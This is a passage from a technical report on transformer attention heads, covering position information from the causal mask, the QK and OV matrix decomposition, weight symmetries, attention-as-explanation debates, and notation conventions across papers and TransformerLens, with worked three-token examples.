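The mask breaks this symmetry, because position 1 has one source, position 2 has two, and so on. Swapping x_1 and x_2 in the three-token example changes the result at position 1 from 1 to −1 and at position 2 from 0 to −1/3, but leaves the result at position 3 unchanged. Without position encodings, the output at the last position of a one-layer model doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, even with the mask.

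A second layer can distinguish the two orderings. After the first layer, the vectors at positions 1 and 2 differ between the orderings, so position 3 no longer reads from the same collection. If the second layer uses the same matrices as the first, its result at position 3 is about 1.15 for the original order and −0.14 after the swap. This is Irie's explanation of why deep causal models can do without position encodings. Irie also calls multi-layer models "fully position-sensitive", meaning that any change at one position changes the output at that position and all later ones. This is better read as a statement about what such models can do than about every model, since a model whose W_O matrices are all zero never moves information between positions.

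The mask does not supply position information by itself. If a text repeats one token, with no start marker and no position encodings, all the values in the first layer are equal. The attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average of these values is the same at every position. The second layer therefore also has identical inputs, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The model must make the same prediction after three repetitions as after three hundred.

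A special start token removes this limit. If a head gives equal weight to all its sources, and the start token has value 1 while every other token has value 0, the result at position i is 1/i, from which later layers can work out the position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that for inputs with a start token, some choice of weights lets the first layer, including its MLP, recover every absolute position. Later layers can then make their scores depend on the distance between two tokens. The theorems do not show that training finds such weights.

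### Experiments on models without position encodings

Irie traces the first results to 2019 work on speech recognition, in which causal language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers trained without position encodings performed well. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) made the finding widely known in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained some models from scratch without position encodings and others with one of three standard kinds. Learned and sinusoidal encodings add a vector for each position to the token's embedding, while ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

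The table gives their results as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The last column is for a model that, like BERT, has no causal mask and fills in hidden tokens. The columns use different data or tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Position encoding | Causal, WikiText-103 (247 million parameters) | Causal, the Pile (1.3 billion parameters) | No causal mask, the Pile |
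|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Removing the encodings ruined the model without a mask but made the causal models only slightly worse. Without encodings, the causal models trailed in every comparison, and their gap to ALiBi widened with longer texts.

Haviv and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's position from its vector after each layer. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. It improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as the probe for the model with learned encodings. They conjectured that the model estimates how many tokens precede each position. When they shuffled the tokens before a chosen position, the average loss on the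 next token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but a model could do so without tracking absolute positions.

Some position information is present before any training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) probed a causal model with random, frozen weights and random input vectors. The probe could estimate positions, and it did better in models with more layers. This is probably because a head with small enough random weights attends almost evenly to the tokens it can see. At position i, its output is then close to an average of i independent values, which has a variance proportional to 1/i, so the output varies less at later positions.

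Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether models could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. They used models of about 107 million parameters and ten synthetic tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. On most of the tasks, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples up to 40. Models without position encodings ranked best overall, ahead of those with ALiBi or rotary encoding, which makes attention scores depend on relative distance. This result is difficult to reconcile with the claim in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that relative encodings are crucial for length generalisation, although results from small models on synthetic tasks may not hold for large models.

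Zuo and Guerzhoy found a case in which removing the encodings made a model more fragile. Their six-layer model learned three-digit addition without them, averaging 99.6% correct. When they removed the connections that add the fourth layer's input to its output, the average fell to 69%, compared with 99.8% for the version with encodings. They had suspected that these connections help preserve position information, but they did not consider their evidence conclusive.

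### Recent work on position information from the mask

More recent studies disagree about what kind of position information the mask provides. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns, their models without position encodings most resembled models with a learned bias for each relative distance. They took this as a sign that training leads to something like a relative encoding. Wu and colleagues argue that the mask only favours earlier tokens, a preference that happens to follow the order of the text, and doesn't simulate a position encoding. Similar attention patterns don't prove that two models use the same method, and Wu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the limit of many layers, doesn't exclude the weights that Kazemnejad and colleagues constructed.

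*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) offers another account, based on the similarity of vectors at nearby positions. The effect is easy to see for a head that attends evenly. Its result at position i + 1 differs from the one at position i by

r_{i+1} − r_i = (v_{i+1} − r_i) / (i + 1)

Results at neighbouring positions share most of their terms, and the difference between them shrinks as the text goes on. This would also fit Haviv and colleagues' finding that their probe was precise near the start of a text and less precise further on.

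The mask also affects models that have position encodings. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) studied models with rotary encoding. Even if scores depend only on the distance i − j, the weights also depend on i, because the softmax at position i has i terms in its denominator. Suppose each step back lowers the score by ln 2, so the exponentials are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A position's weight on itself is then 1 at position 1, 2/3 at position 2 and 4/7 at position 3. This weight soon settles near 1/2, so the effect is strongest at the start of a text. If all the scores are equal, the weight is 1/i and keeps falling.

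To measure the effect, Ruscio and colleagues fitted attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models as a function of distance alone, then checked how much adding absolute positions improved the fit. The improvement was small but statistically significant in the heads where it was largest, and it was concentrated in the first 25 tokens. They then removed the mask from the trained models and measured again. At the first five positions, they attributed 80% of the effect to the mask in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. These shares are approximate, because the calculation assumes that the mask's contribution and the remainder add up, and removing the mask also changes the vectors inside the model. They also write the regression for scores before the softmax, where the denominator does not appear.

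Ruscio and colleagues trace the remainder to the vectors themselves, particularly the one at the first position. By the induction proof, that vector depends only on the first token in every layer. In many models, every text begins with the same start token, so the vector is identical for all texts and any later head that reads it receives a constant signal. When the researchers replaced the start token's embedding in a Llama model running without the mask, about 40% of the remaining effect at the earliest positions disappeared.

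## Rewriting a head as two matrices: where it looks and what it moves

A head has four learned matrices, but they affect its output only in pairs. W_Q and W_K together determine the scores, and so where the head looks, while W_V and W_O together determine what it moves from each source. Interpretability researchers therefore multiply out each pair and describe the head by the two products.

### Deriving the QK and OV matrices

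In matrix notation, the dot product of a query and a key is q_iᵀ k_j. Substituting q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j, and using the rule that transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, gives

q_iᵀ k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The two matrices in the middle form the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. It has d_model rows and d_model columns, and it gives the score directly from the two input vectors:

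s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head

The head's output is W_O times the weighted sum of the values. Because multiplication by W_O is linear, it can move inside the sum:

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, is also d_model by d_model. McCormick (2025) calls W_OV x_j a "message", the vector that position j provides to a destination that attends to it.

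For the three-token example, the products are

W_QK = ln 2 · [[1, 2], [0, 0]]  W_OV = [[2, −2], [1, −1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. To recover the score s_32, multiply W_QK by x_2 = (0, 1), which gives ln 2 · (2, 0), and take the dot product with x_3 = (1, 1). The result is 2 ln 2, as before. To recover the output at position 3, multiply each input by W_OV. The messages are (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and weighting them by 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 gives (−2/7, −1/7).

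This form makes several facts about the head easier to see. The second row of W_QK is zero, so the second entry of a destination's vector has no effect on where the head looks. The second entry of a source's vector, however, counts twice as much as the first, so W_QK is not symmetric. The two columns of W_OV are negatives of each other, so a source with two equal entries, such as source 3, adds nothing to the output, however much weight it gets.

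A head can also attend based on one property and move another. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) both have a key of 2, so any destination gives them the same score. Their messages are (4, 2) and (−2, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model in this form would be "horribly inefficient". With d_model = 768 and d_head = 64, multiplying a vector by W_OV takes 589,824 multiplications, while applying W_V and then W_O takes 98,304. Programs therefore keep the four matrices separate, and researchers compute the products only to analyse them.

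### Low rank

W_QK and W_OV are each a product of two matrices with inner dimension d_head, so neither can have rank above d_head. At the larger size, they are 768 by 768 matrices of rank at most 64. In the example, both have rank one, since every row of W_QK is a multiple of (1, 2) and every row of W_OV is a multiple of (1, −1).

Because of the low rank, at most 64 independent directions in a source's vector affect its key, so at least 704 have no effect on its score. A different set of at most 64 directions affects its message. According to notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, the weights alone determine W_OV's subspaces. A new text changes the vectors and the attention pattern, but the head still reads and writes information along the same directions.

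### Queries, keys and values have no preferred axes

Many different choices of W_Q and W_K give the same W_QK. Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns, replace W_Q with M W_Q, and replace W_K with M^(−T) W_K, where M^(−T) is the inverse of the transpose of M. Then

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M^(−T) W_K) = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M^(−T) W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

The queries and keys change, but every score stays the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives this transformation and notes that it also leaves the attention weights and all later outputs unchanged. In the three-token example, M is a single nonzero number. Setting it to 1/ln 2 moves the factor ln 2 from W_Q to W_K, so the queries become 1, 0 and 1, and the keys become ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2.

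Similarly, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^(−1) changes the values but not the messages. At the larger size, M and N each contain 4,096 free numbers, so 8,192 of the head's 196,608 parameters, about 4%, do not affect what it computes.

Consequently, the third entry of a query has no meaning of its own, because a suitable M could mix it with the other 63 entries without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat queries, keys and values as intermediate results in computing the two products, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the products as the canonical description of a head.

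Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that if two attention layers with the same number of heads give the same outputs for all inputs, their weights can differ only by matrices like M and N for each head and by the order of the heads. The theorem assumes that each product has the highest rank its inner dimension allows, and that no two heads in a layer have the same W_QK. Two heads with the same W_QK would have identical attention patterns, so moving part of one head's W_OV to the other would not change their combined output.

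Tran and colleagues state the theorem for attention without a mask, but it also holds for causal heads. The last position in a text can attend to every position, so its output is the same with or without a mask. Without a mask, reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs, so any position's output can be found by moving that position's input to the end. Two causal layers that give the same outputs on every input must therefore also do so when the mask is removed.

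The theorem covers all possible input vectors, but a trained model produces only some of them. For example, if the same entry equals 1 in every vector, W_QK can contain a term that adds the same amount to every score in a row. The softmax cancels this term, so some large entries of W_QK may have no effect on the attention pattern.

These freedoms matter when researchers compare or combine models. Reversing the signs of both W_Q and W_K leaves a head's function unchanged, but averaging the original and reversed weights gives zero for both matrices and destroys the attention pattern. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) therefore treats these freedoms as part of the model-merging problem. Gradients also depend on which equivalent weights are chosen. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers multiplying W_Q by a number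 c and dividing W_K by c. This leaves the scores unchanged, but the gradient for W_Q shrinks by a factor of c and the gradient for W_K grows by the same factor. Ranking heads by gradient size can therefore give different results for models that behave identically.

### Designs that restrict the freedom

Rotary position encoding leaves less freedom in choosing M. It rotates pairs of query and key entries by angles that depend on position, which places a rotation R between W_Qᵀ and W_K. The score at distance Δ = i − j then uses W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K, so the head has a separate QK matrix for each distance, and M must leave all of them unchanged. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that this leaves only one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of entries. For d_head = 64, M then has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Because M can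 no longer mix entries from different pairs, the pairs themselves become meaningful. The freedom in W_V and W_O is unaffected.

In other models, groups of heads share their keys and values, so a change to the shared W_K must work with the W_Q of every head in the group. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that such a group has one M and one N, instead of one pair per head.

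In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) removes the freedom in the values by passing each entry through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. An entry can then indicate how strongly some feature is present. With additional training pressure towards selective values, between 44% and 62% of the value entries in models with 125 million parameters became selective detectors. However, because the sigmoid is nonlinear and comes between W_V and W_O, the two matrices no longer multiply into a single W_OV.

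We can also leave the head unchanged and take axes from the products. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The example's W_OV has one part, with input direction (1, −1)/√2, output direction (2, 1)/√5 and strength √10. These directions don't depend on M or N. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used this method in *Beyond Components* and found several overlapping functions within single heads, although they could not fully interpret some of the directions.

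### The tensor form A ⊗ W_OV

The formula for the output contains two separate operations. The attention pattern A mixes positions, treating every entry of a vector alike. W_OV transforms each vector in the same way, whatever its position. Elhage and colleagues write the combination as a tensor product:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) · x

They derive it from the three steps that follow the computation of A. With Id for the identity, which changes nothing, the steps are

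h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O) · (A ⊗ Id) · (Id ⊗ W_V) · x

We multiply tensor products by multiplying the left-hand factors together and the right-hand factors together. This gives Id · A · Id = A on the left and W_O · Id · W_V = W_OV on the right.

The order of mixing and transforming doesn't matter. In the example, if we first mix the inputs using position 3's weights, we get 1/7 × (1, 0) + 2/7 × (0, 1) + 4/7 × (1, 1) = (5/7, 6/7). Multiplying this by W_OV gives (−2/7, −1/7), the same output as before.

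If we stack the n input vectors into a single column, we can also write A ⊗ W_OV as one large matrix whose block in row i and column j is A_ij W_OV. For the three-token example, this is a 6 by 6 matrix. Its bottom row of blocks is 1/7 W_OV, 2/7 W_OV and 4/7 W_OV, and the mask makes every block above the diagonal zero. A head uses the same matrix W_OV for every pair of positions and varies only the number A_ij in front of it, whereas a general linear function of the whole text could use a different matrix for each pair.

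Huben and Morris prove that if the mask lets each position attend only to itself, A is the identity and the head multiplies each vector by W_OV. W_QK then has no effect. It also has no effect at position 1 of any causal head, where the output is always W_OV x_1.

### Holding the attention pattern fixed

If we hold a model's recorded attention patterns fixed, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues described earlier, A ⊗ W_OV is a linear function. In a model made only of attention heads, without biases or normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. We can therefore split an input into parts and calculate exactly how much each part contributes to the logits.

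In the example, x_3 = (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the weight fixed at 4/7, these two parts contribute (8/7, 4/7) and (−8/7, −4/7) to the output at position 3. The two contributions cancel, so source 3 contributes zero in total.

The fixed pattern is less reliable for predicting the effect of changing the input. Suppose we remove the second part, so that x_3 becomes (1, 0). With the pattern frozen, the predicted output is (6/7, 3/7). But removing this part also lowers position 3's key from 3 to 1. If the head recomputes its pattern, the weights become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the output is (0, 0). The frozen calculation correctly divides up the original output, but it leaves out how the input affects A.

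Researchers still use frozen patterns to analyse language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component and draws a graph of how features affect one another on a given prompt. The method keeps the prompt's attention patterns fixed so that the connections in the graph are linear. Such a graph can show that information came from an earlier word, but not why a head attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends these graphs to explain the attention patterns themselves.

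### Studying the two matrices separately

Changing a head's W_OV has no effect on that head's own attention pattern, and changing its W_QK has no effect on any of its messages. Once a source's attention weight is set, its contribution depends only on its own vector and W_OV.

But a head's behaviour depends on both matrices together. Elhage and colleagues give an example from one-layer models, in which a head increases the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" in both cases, so it moves the same information. Suppose that attending fully to "keep" would add 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", and that "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8. The head then adds 2.4 to both logits in both contexts, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Changing the weight for "in" would change both logits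 equally, so this head can't favour "mind" after "in" without also favouring "bay", though other parts of the model may partly compensate.

Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models and suggest that the head probably still helps the model overall. W_QK shows that "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and W_OV, once multiplied out to the vocabulary, shows that "keep" promotes "mind" and "bay". The incorrect pairings, "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", appear only when we combine the two matrices.

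Training also links the matrices. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores depends on the values, so what W_QK learns depends on what W_OV moves. If W_OV were zero, the loss would not depend on the scores and W_QK would receive no gradient. In a model with several layers, later heads also compute their scores from vectors that include the outputs of earlier heads.

Researchers disagree about which half of a head is easier to understand, but their judgements are compatible because they concern different objects. Oskin describes the attention pattern as already legible because we can plot it, and the values as opaque. The LessWrong forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* analysed one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B from its weights alone and found the OV side generally easier to interpret. A plotted pattern shows where a head looked in one text, while understanding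 W_QK requires explaining why the head would look there in any text. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, say that tools for explaining this are still lacking, and they propose splitting the space of queries and keys into interpretable low-rank parts.

### Value-weighted patterns

An attention pattern alone can be misleading about what a head moves, because a position with a large attention weight may have a small value vector, as an attention sink does. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues plot value-weighted patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the source's value vector. They note that Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced the same approach.

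At position 3 in the example, the values have lengths 1, 1 and 0, so the weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 become 1/7, 2/7 and 0. The source with the most attention correctly disappears from the plot, because the head moves nothing from it.

But the length of a value vector depends on the arbitrary choice of N. Suppose two sources have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of length 1. We can double the first entry of every value and halve the matching column of W_O without changing the head's behaviour, but the lengths become 2 and 1. The length of the message W_OV x_j doesn't depend on N, so using it instead avoids this problem.

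| Source, seen from position 3 | Attention weight | Weight × length of value | Weight × length of message | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.32 | (2/7, 1/7) |
| 2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0.64 | (−4/7, −2/7) |
| 3 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Lengths also don't account for direction. The lengths of the weighted messages from sources 1 and 2 add up to 0.96, but the messages point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the output has a length of only 0.32. Even a long output may have little effect on the prediction, since the effect also depends on what the rest of the model does with it.

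### Attention weights as explanations

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found, across a range of language tasks, that attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. The paper concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, although people often treat the weights as measures of how much each word mattered to a prediction because they are positive and sum to one.

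In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a procedure that trains a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention. They found alternative weights this way, but these did poorly on a separate diagnostic test, so their existence was not enough to show that the original weights were useless.

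According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate mainly involved text classifiers built on recurrent networks, each with a single attention mechanism. A transformer, by contrast, has many heads in many layers, so there are more ways for its attention weights to be misleading.

The two-matrix form shows why different attention weights can have the same effect. At position 3 in the example, the values are 1, −1 and 0, so the result is the weight on source 1 minus the weight on source 2. Weights of 3/7, 4/7 and 0 give the same output as the original 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and so do weights of 0, 1/7 and 6/7. The weight on source 3 can be anything from 0 to 6/7. For a head with d_head = 64, the weights must meet 64 conditions to keep the result the same and one more to sum to one. Whenever more than 65 sources are available, other positive weights therefore give exactly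 the same result. These alternatives show that the output doesn't determine the weights, but they don't show that the weights explain nothing, because the head did use its original weights and W_QK might be unable to produce the alternatives on real text.

Disagreement with gradients is also ambiguous evidence, because gradients can be misleading too. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head's softmax saturates, a gradient-based method could assign little importance to information that was crucial to where the head attended.

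Their answer to the dispute is limited to attention-only models. They consider attention patterns straightforward to interpret when heads act alone, especially since researchers can also calculate each head's effect on the logits. This calculation is necessary even for a single head, as source 3 in the example shows. The patterns can mislead when heads in different layers interact. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the wider debate.

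Elhage and colleagues illustrate both cases with the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Its attention pattern is informative because it points to the token that the head predicts will come next. But the head can find that token only because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it. The earlier head's pattern shows that it attends to the previous token, but not that a later head uses that copied information to determine where it attends.

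## Notation: how different sources write the same head

TransformerLens, a Python library for inspecting the internals of language models, defines the OV matrix as W_V W_O in *transformer_lens.components*, while Elhage and colleagues write W_O W_V. The library's developers explain that the order differs because their code multiplies by weight matrices on the right, while Elhage and colleagues multiply on the left.

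Both orders are correct, because the two sources lay out a token's vector differently. The query is W_Q x_i if the vector is a column, as in the earlier sections, and x_i W_Q if it is a row. In the row form, W_Q has d_model rows and d_head columns and is the transpose of the W_Q in the column form, although both have the same name. Phuong and Hutter use column vectors, which they describe as more common in mathematics, and say that transformer papers use row vectors by default.

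*Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) recommends a common notation to help readers with other papers, but published definitions still differ in several ways. The table below compares six of them. The most recent is from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), a paper that traces which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend to a given position. The shapes for TransformerLens come from *transformer_lens.components.attention*. The two products for Vaswani and colleagues follow the restatement by Huben and Morris.

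A dagger marks an entry that follows from the shapes of the source's other matrices. The names d_k, d_attn and R all stand for d_head, and D stands for d_model.

| Source | Tokens | Shape of W_Q | QK product | OV product | Query index of the pattern | Mask | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Rows | d_model × d_k | W_Q W_Kᵀ | W_V W_O | Row | Forbidden scores become −∞ | Scores divided by √d_k |
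| Elhage and colleagues | Columns in the attention formula, rows in the list of shapes | d_head × d_model | W_Qᵀ W_K | W_O W_V | Row | A star on the softmax | Not in the formula |
| Phuong and Hutter | Columns | d_attn × d_model | W_Kᵀ W_Q † | W_O W_V † | Column | −∞ unless key ≤ query | Scores divided by √d_attn |
| Huben and Morris | Rows | d_model × d_k † | W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_k | W_V W_O | Row | Exponentials times a 0/1 matrix Λ | Inside W_QK |
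| TransformerLens | Rows | d_model × d_head for each head | W_Q W_Kᵀ † | W_V W_O | Row | A function applied to the scores | A separate number, attn_scale |
| Franco and colleagues | Rows | D × R | W_Q W_Kᵀ, named Ω | W_V W_O † | Row | −∞ where destination < source | Scores divided by √R |

### One formula in six notations

To translate between the conventions, put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the head's outputs as the columns of Y. The weighted sum from the previous sections becomes

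Y = W_O W_V X Aᵀ

Transposing both sides reverses the order of the factors:

Yᵀ = A Xᵀ W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ

An author who uses row vectors gives the names Y, X, W_V and W_O to the transposed matrices, so the same equation reads Y = A X W_V W_O. Each source has its own version of it:

| Source | Output of one head for a whole text |
|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_k) V W_O, where V = X W_V |
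| Elhage and colleagues | (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x |
| Phuong and Hutter, without biases | W_O V softmax(S / √d_attn), where V = W_V X and S is Kᵀ Q after masking |
| Huben and Morris | msoftmax(X W_QK Xᵀ, Λ) X W_OV |
| TransformerLens | pattern @ residual @ W_V @ W_O |
| Franco and colleagues | A X W_V W_O †, where row d of A is Softmax(A′_d / √R) |

Here msoftmax is a softmax with the mask as its second argument, @ is Python's symbol for matrix multiplication, and A′_d is the row of unscaled scores for destination d.

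In the three-token example, the row version of W_V is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the row version of W_O is [2, 1]. Their product W_V W_O is [[2, 1], [−2, −1]], the transpose of the earlier W_OV. The third row of AX is (5/7, 6/7), and multiplying it on the right by W_V W_O gives (−2/7, −1/7), the same output as before.

Switching from column vectors to row vectors transposes the OV matrix but not the QK matrix, because a score already has one vector on each side of the QK matrix. The row version W_Q W_Kᵀ and the column version W_Qᵀ W_K are the same matrix, which in the example is ln 2 · [[1, 2], [0, 0]]. Putting the key before the query does transpose it. Phuong and Hutter compute Kᵀ Q, so their product would be ln 2 · [[1, 0], [2, 0]], even though they use column vectors as Elhage and colleagues do. We therefore have to check the OV and QK products separately.

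### Eigenvalues, and what else survives a transposition

Interpretability researchers often summarise these matrices by their eigenvalues. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, divides the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes. A value near 1 means the eigenvalues are mostly positive, and a value near −1 means they are mostly negative. A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so this measure is the same in either convention. In the three-token example, both versions of W_OV have eigenvalues 1 and 0.

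The eigenvectors do change. Numerical software normally returns the vectors that satisfy Mv = λv. For eigenvalue 1, it returns (2, 1) for the column version of W_OV, which is the direction the head writes in, and (1, −1) for the row version, which is the direction the head reads from. A researcher could therefore confuse the head's input with its output by taking the product from TransformerLens and interpreting its eigenvectors under the convention of Elhage and colleagues. Singular vectors also depend on the convention. Franco and colleagues take the left singular vectors of Ω as query-side directions, but if the key came first, those vectors would be key-side directions.

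Swapping the factors of W_O W_V without transposing them also gives W_V W_O. With column vectors, this product is only d_head by d_head, so it differs from the W_V W_O of the row convention.

| In the three-token example | W_O W_V, column convention | W_V W_O, row convention | W_V W_O, column convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 1 × 1 |
| Nonzero eigenvalue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the diagonal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
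| Frobenius norm | √10 | √10 | 1 |

Moving one factor from the front of a matrix product to the back preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues use this to save computation. An OV matrix extended to the vocabulary is about 50,000 by 50,000, but they can compute its nonzero eigenvalues from a 64 by 64 matrix.

The shortcut does not preserve the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After publishing their paper, Elhage and colleagues found that their software had also used the shortcut for this norm when they tried to measure how strongly second-layer heads use the output of first-layer heads. The error made one diagram wrong, and the corrected version shows more interaction between heads than the original.

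### The same inequality in two masks

Phuong and Hutter correctly allow an entry of the attention pattern when its row number is less than or equal to its column number. Huben and Morris use the same rule in their formula for the usual causal mask in the September 2023 version of their paper, but there it is wrong.

Phuong and Hutter put keys in rows and queries in columns, and their softmax makes each column sum to one. In the three-token example, their pattern has columns (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). This is the transpose of the earlier table of weights, and each query still attends only to keys at its own and earlier positions.

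Huben and Morris put queries in rows, so their printed rule, i ≤ j, lets each position attend to itself and later positions. In the example, position 1 would attend to all three tokens and give −1/7 instead of 1, while position 3 would attend only to itself. Their text makes clear that they meant j ≤ i, since they call the matrix "subdiagonal" and say it hides later tokens from earlier ones. The error does not affect their theorems, which either specify another mask or hold for any mask.

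The same paper has two smaller slips that could confuse a reader who checks the algebra. A remark on factoring the matrices makes both W_V and W_O single columns, so the product W_V W_O is undefined until we turn W_O into a row. The proof that weights can imitate a mask first uses A_1 for the approximate pattern and A_2 for the exact one, but the case analysis swaps the two names.

### Shapes and indices that do not match

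Elhage and colleagues write the attention pattern as softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x). Their list of notation gives x one row per position, but this formula requires one column per position. With rows, the expression inside the softmax would be x W_Qᵀ W_K xᵀ. The row layout does, however, suit their tensor notation, in which applying A ⊗ W_OV to x gives A x W_OVᵀ.

The formula also leaves out the scaling and the mask. The mask appears later, as a star on the softmax. Implementing the formula as printed for a head with d_head = 64 gives scores eight times too large, which makes the attention weights too extreme.

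Their subscripts also change meaning. In v_i = W_V x_i, the subscript is a position, but in their analysis of two-layer models, x_0 and x_1 are the vectors at all positions before and after the first layer. They also misplace a transpose in that analysis. The formula A_qᵀ x W y A_k is for scores computed after earlier heads have moved information on the query side, through A_q, and on the key side, through A_k. Since the rows of their patterns are destinations, the formula should be A_q x W y A_kᵀ. The printed version would move information from later positions to earlier ones.

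Adhikari combines two conventions for the unembedding. The formula W_U W_O W_V W_E requires W_U to have one row per vocabulary token, but another formula computes a token's logit by multiplying the final vector by a column of W_U, which requires one column per token. Using the wrong orientation would normally cause an error, but Adhikari's models have a vocabulary of eight tokens and vectors of length eight, so W_U is square and the code would run with either orientation.

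Franco and colleagues write positions as superscripts, so x^d is the vector at destination d, not a power of x. They also write the k-th singular value as σ^k in the appendix, but as σ_k in the main text.

### Names and axes in code

The word "score" can mean the dot product before or after scaling. Phuong and Hutter use it for the unscaled product, as do Franco and colleagues, while earlier sections of this report use it for the scaled one. "Result" is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues use it for a vector, r_i, with d_head entries. In the source code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py*, the array called hook_result has d_model entries per head, so it corresponds to the output after W_O. The array with d_head entries per head is called hook_z.

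The order of the axes also varies within the library. Queries, keys and values have the order (batch, position, head, entry), while patterns have the order (batch, head, query position, key position). To select one head, a program has to index the third axis of a query array but the second axis of a pattern.

With a key-value cache, the pattern may not be square. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.abstract_attention*, the causal mask function takes an offset for the tokens already in the cache. If the cache holds three tokens and the model receives a fourth, the pattern has one row and four columns, and that row is for position 4. Without the offset, the row would be treated as position 1, and the rule j ≤ i would leave only source 1. For the fourth token in the earlier example, the result would be 1 instead of 0.2.

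The same page lists two kinds of head that the usual mask and √d_head scaling would not reproduce. Some heads in GPT-Neo can look back only 256 tokens, and the models labelled stanford-gpt2 also divide their scores by a number that grows with each layer.

Code can also express a mask as true and false values. In one attention module in PyTorch's documentation, True in row i and column j means that token i attends to token j. If the caller provides no mask, the module applies a causal mask.

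### What each notation is good for

Vaswani and colleagues join the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. McCormick (2025) writes in *Reframing Attention* that their equations reflect what runs efficiently on a GPU, and that viewing all heads together makes it harder to see what a single head does. Elhage and colleagues note that the single large multiplication is more efficient, but they prefer to give each head its own output matrix, W_O.

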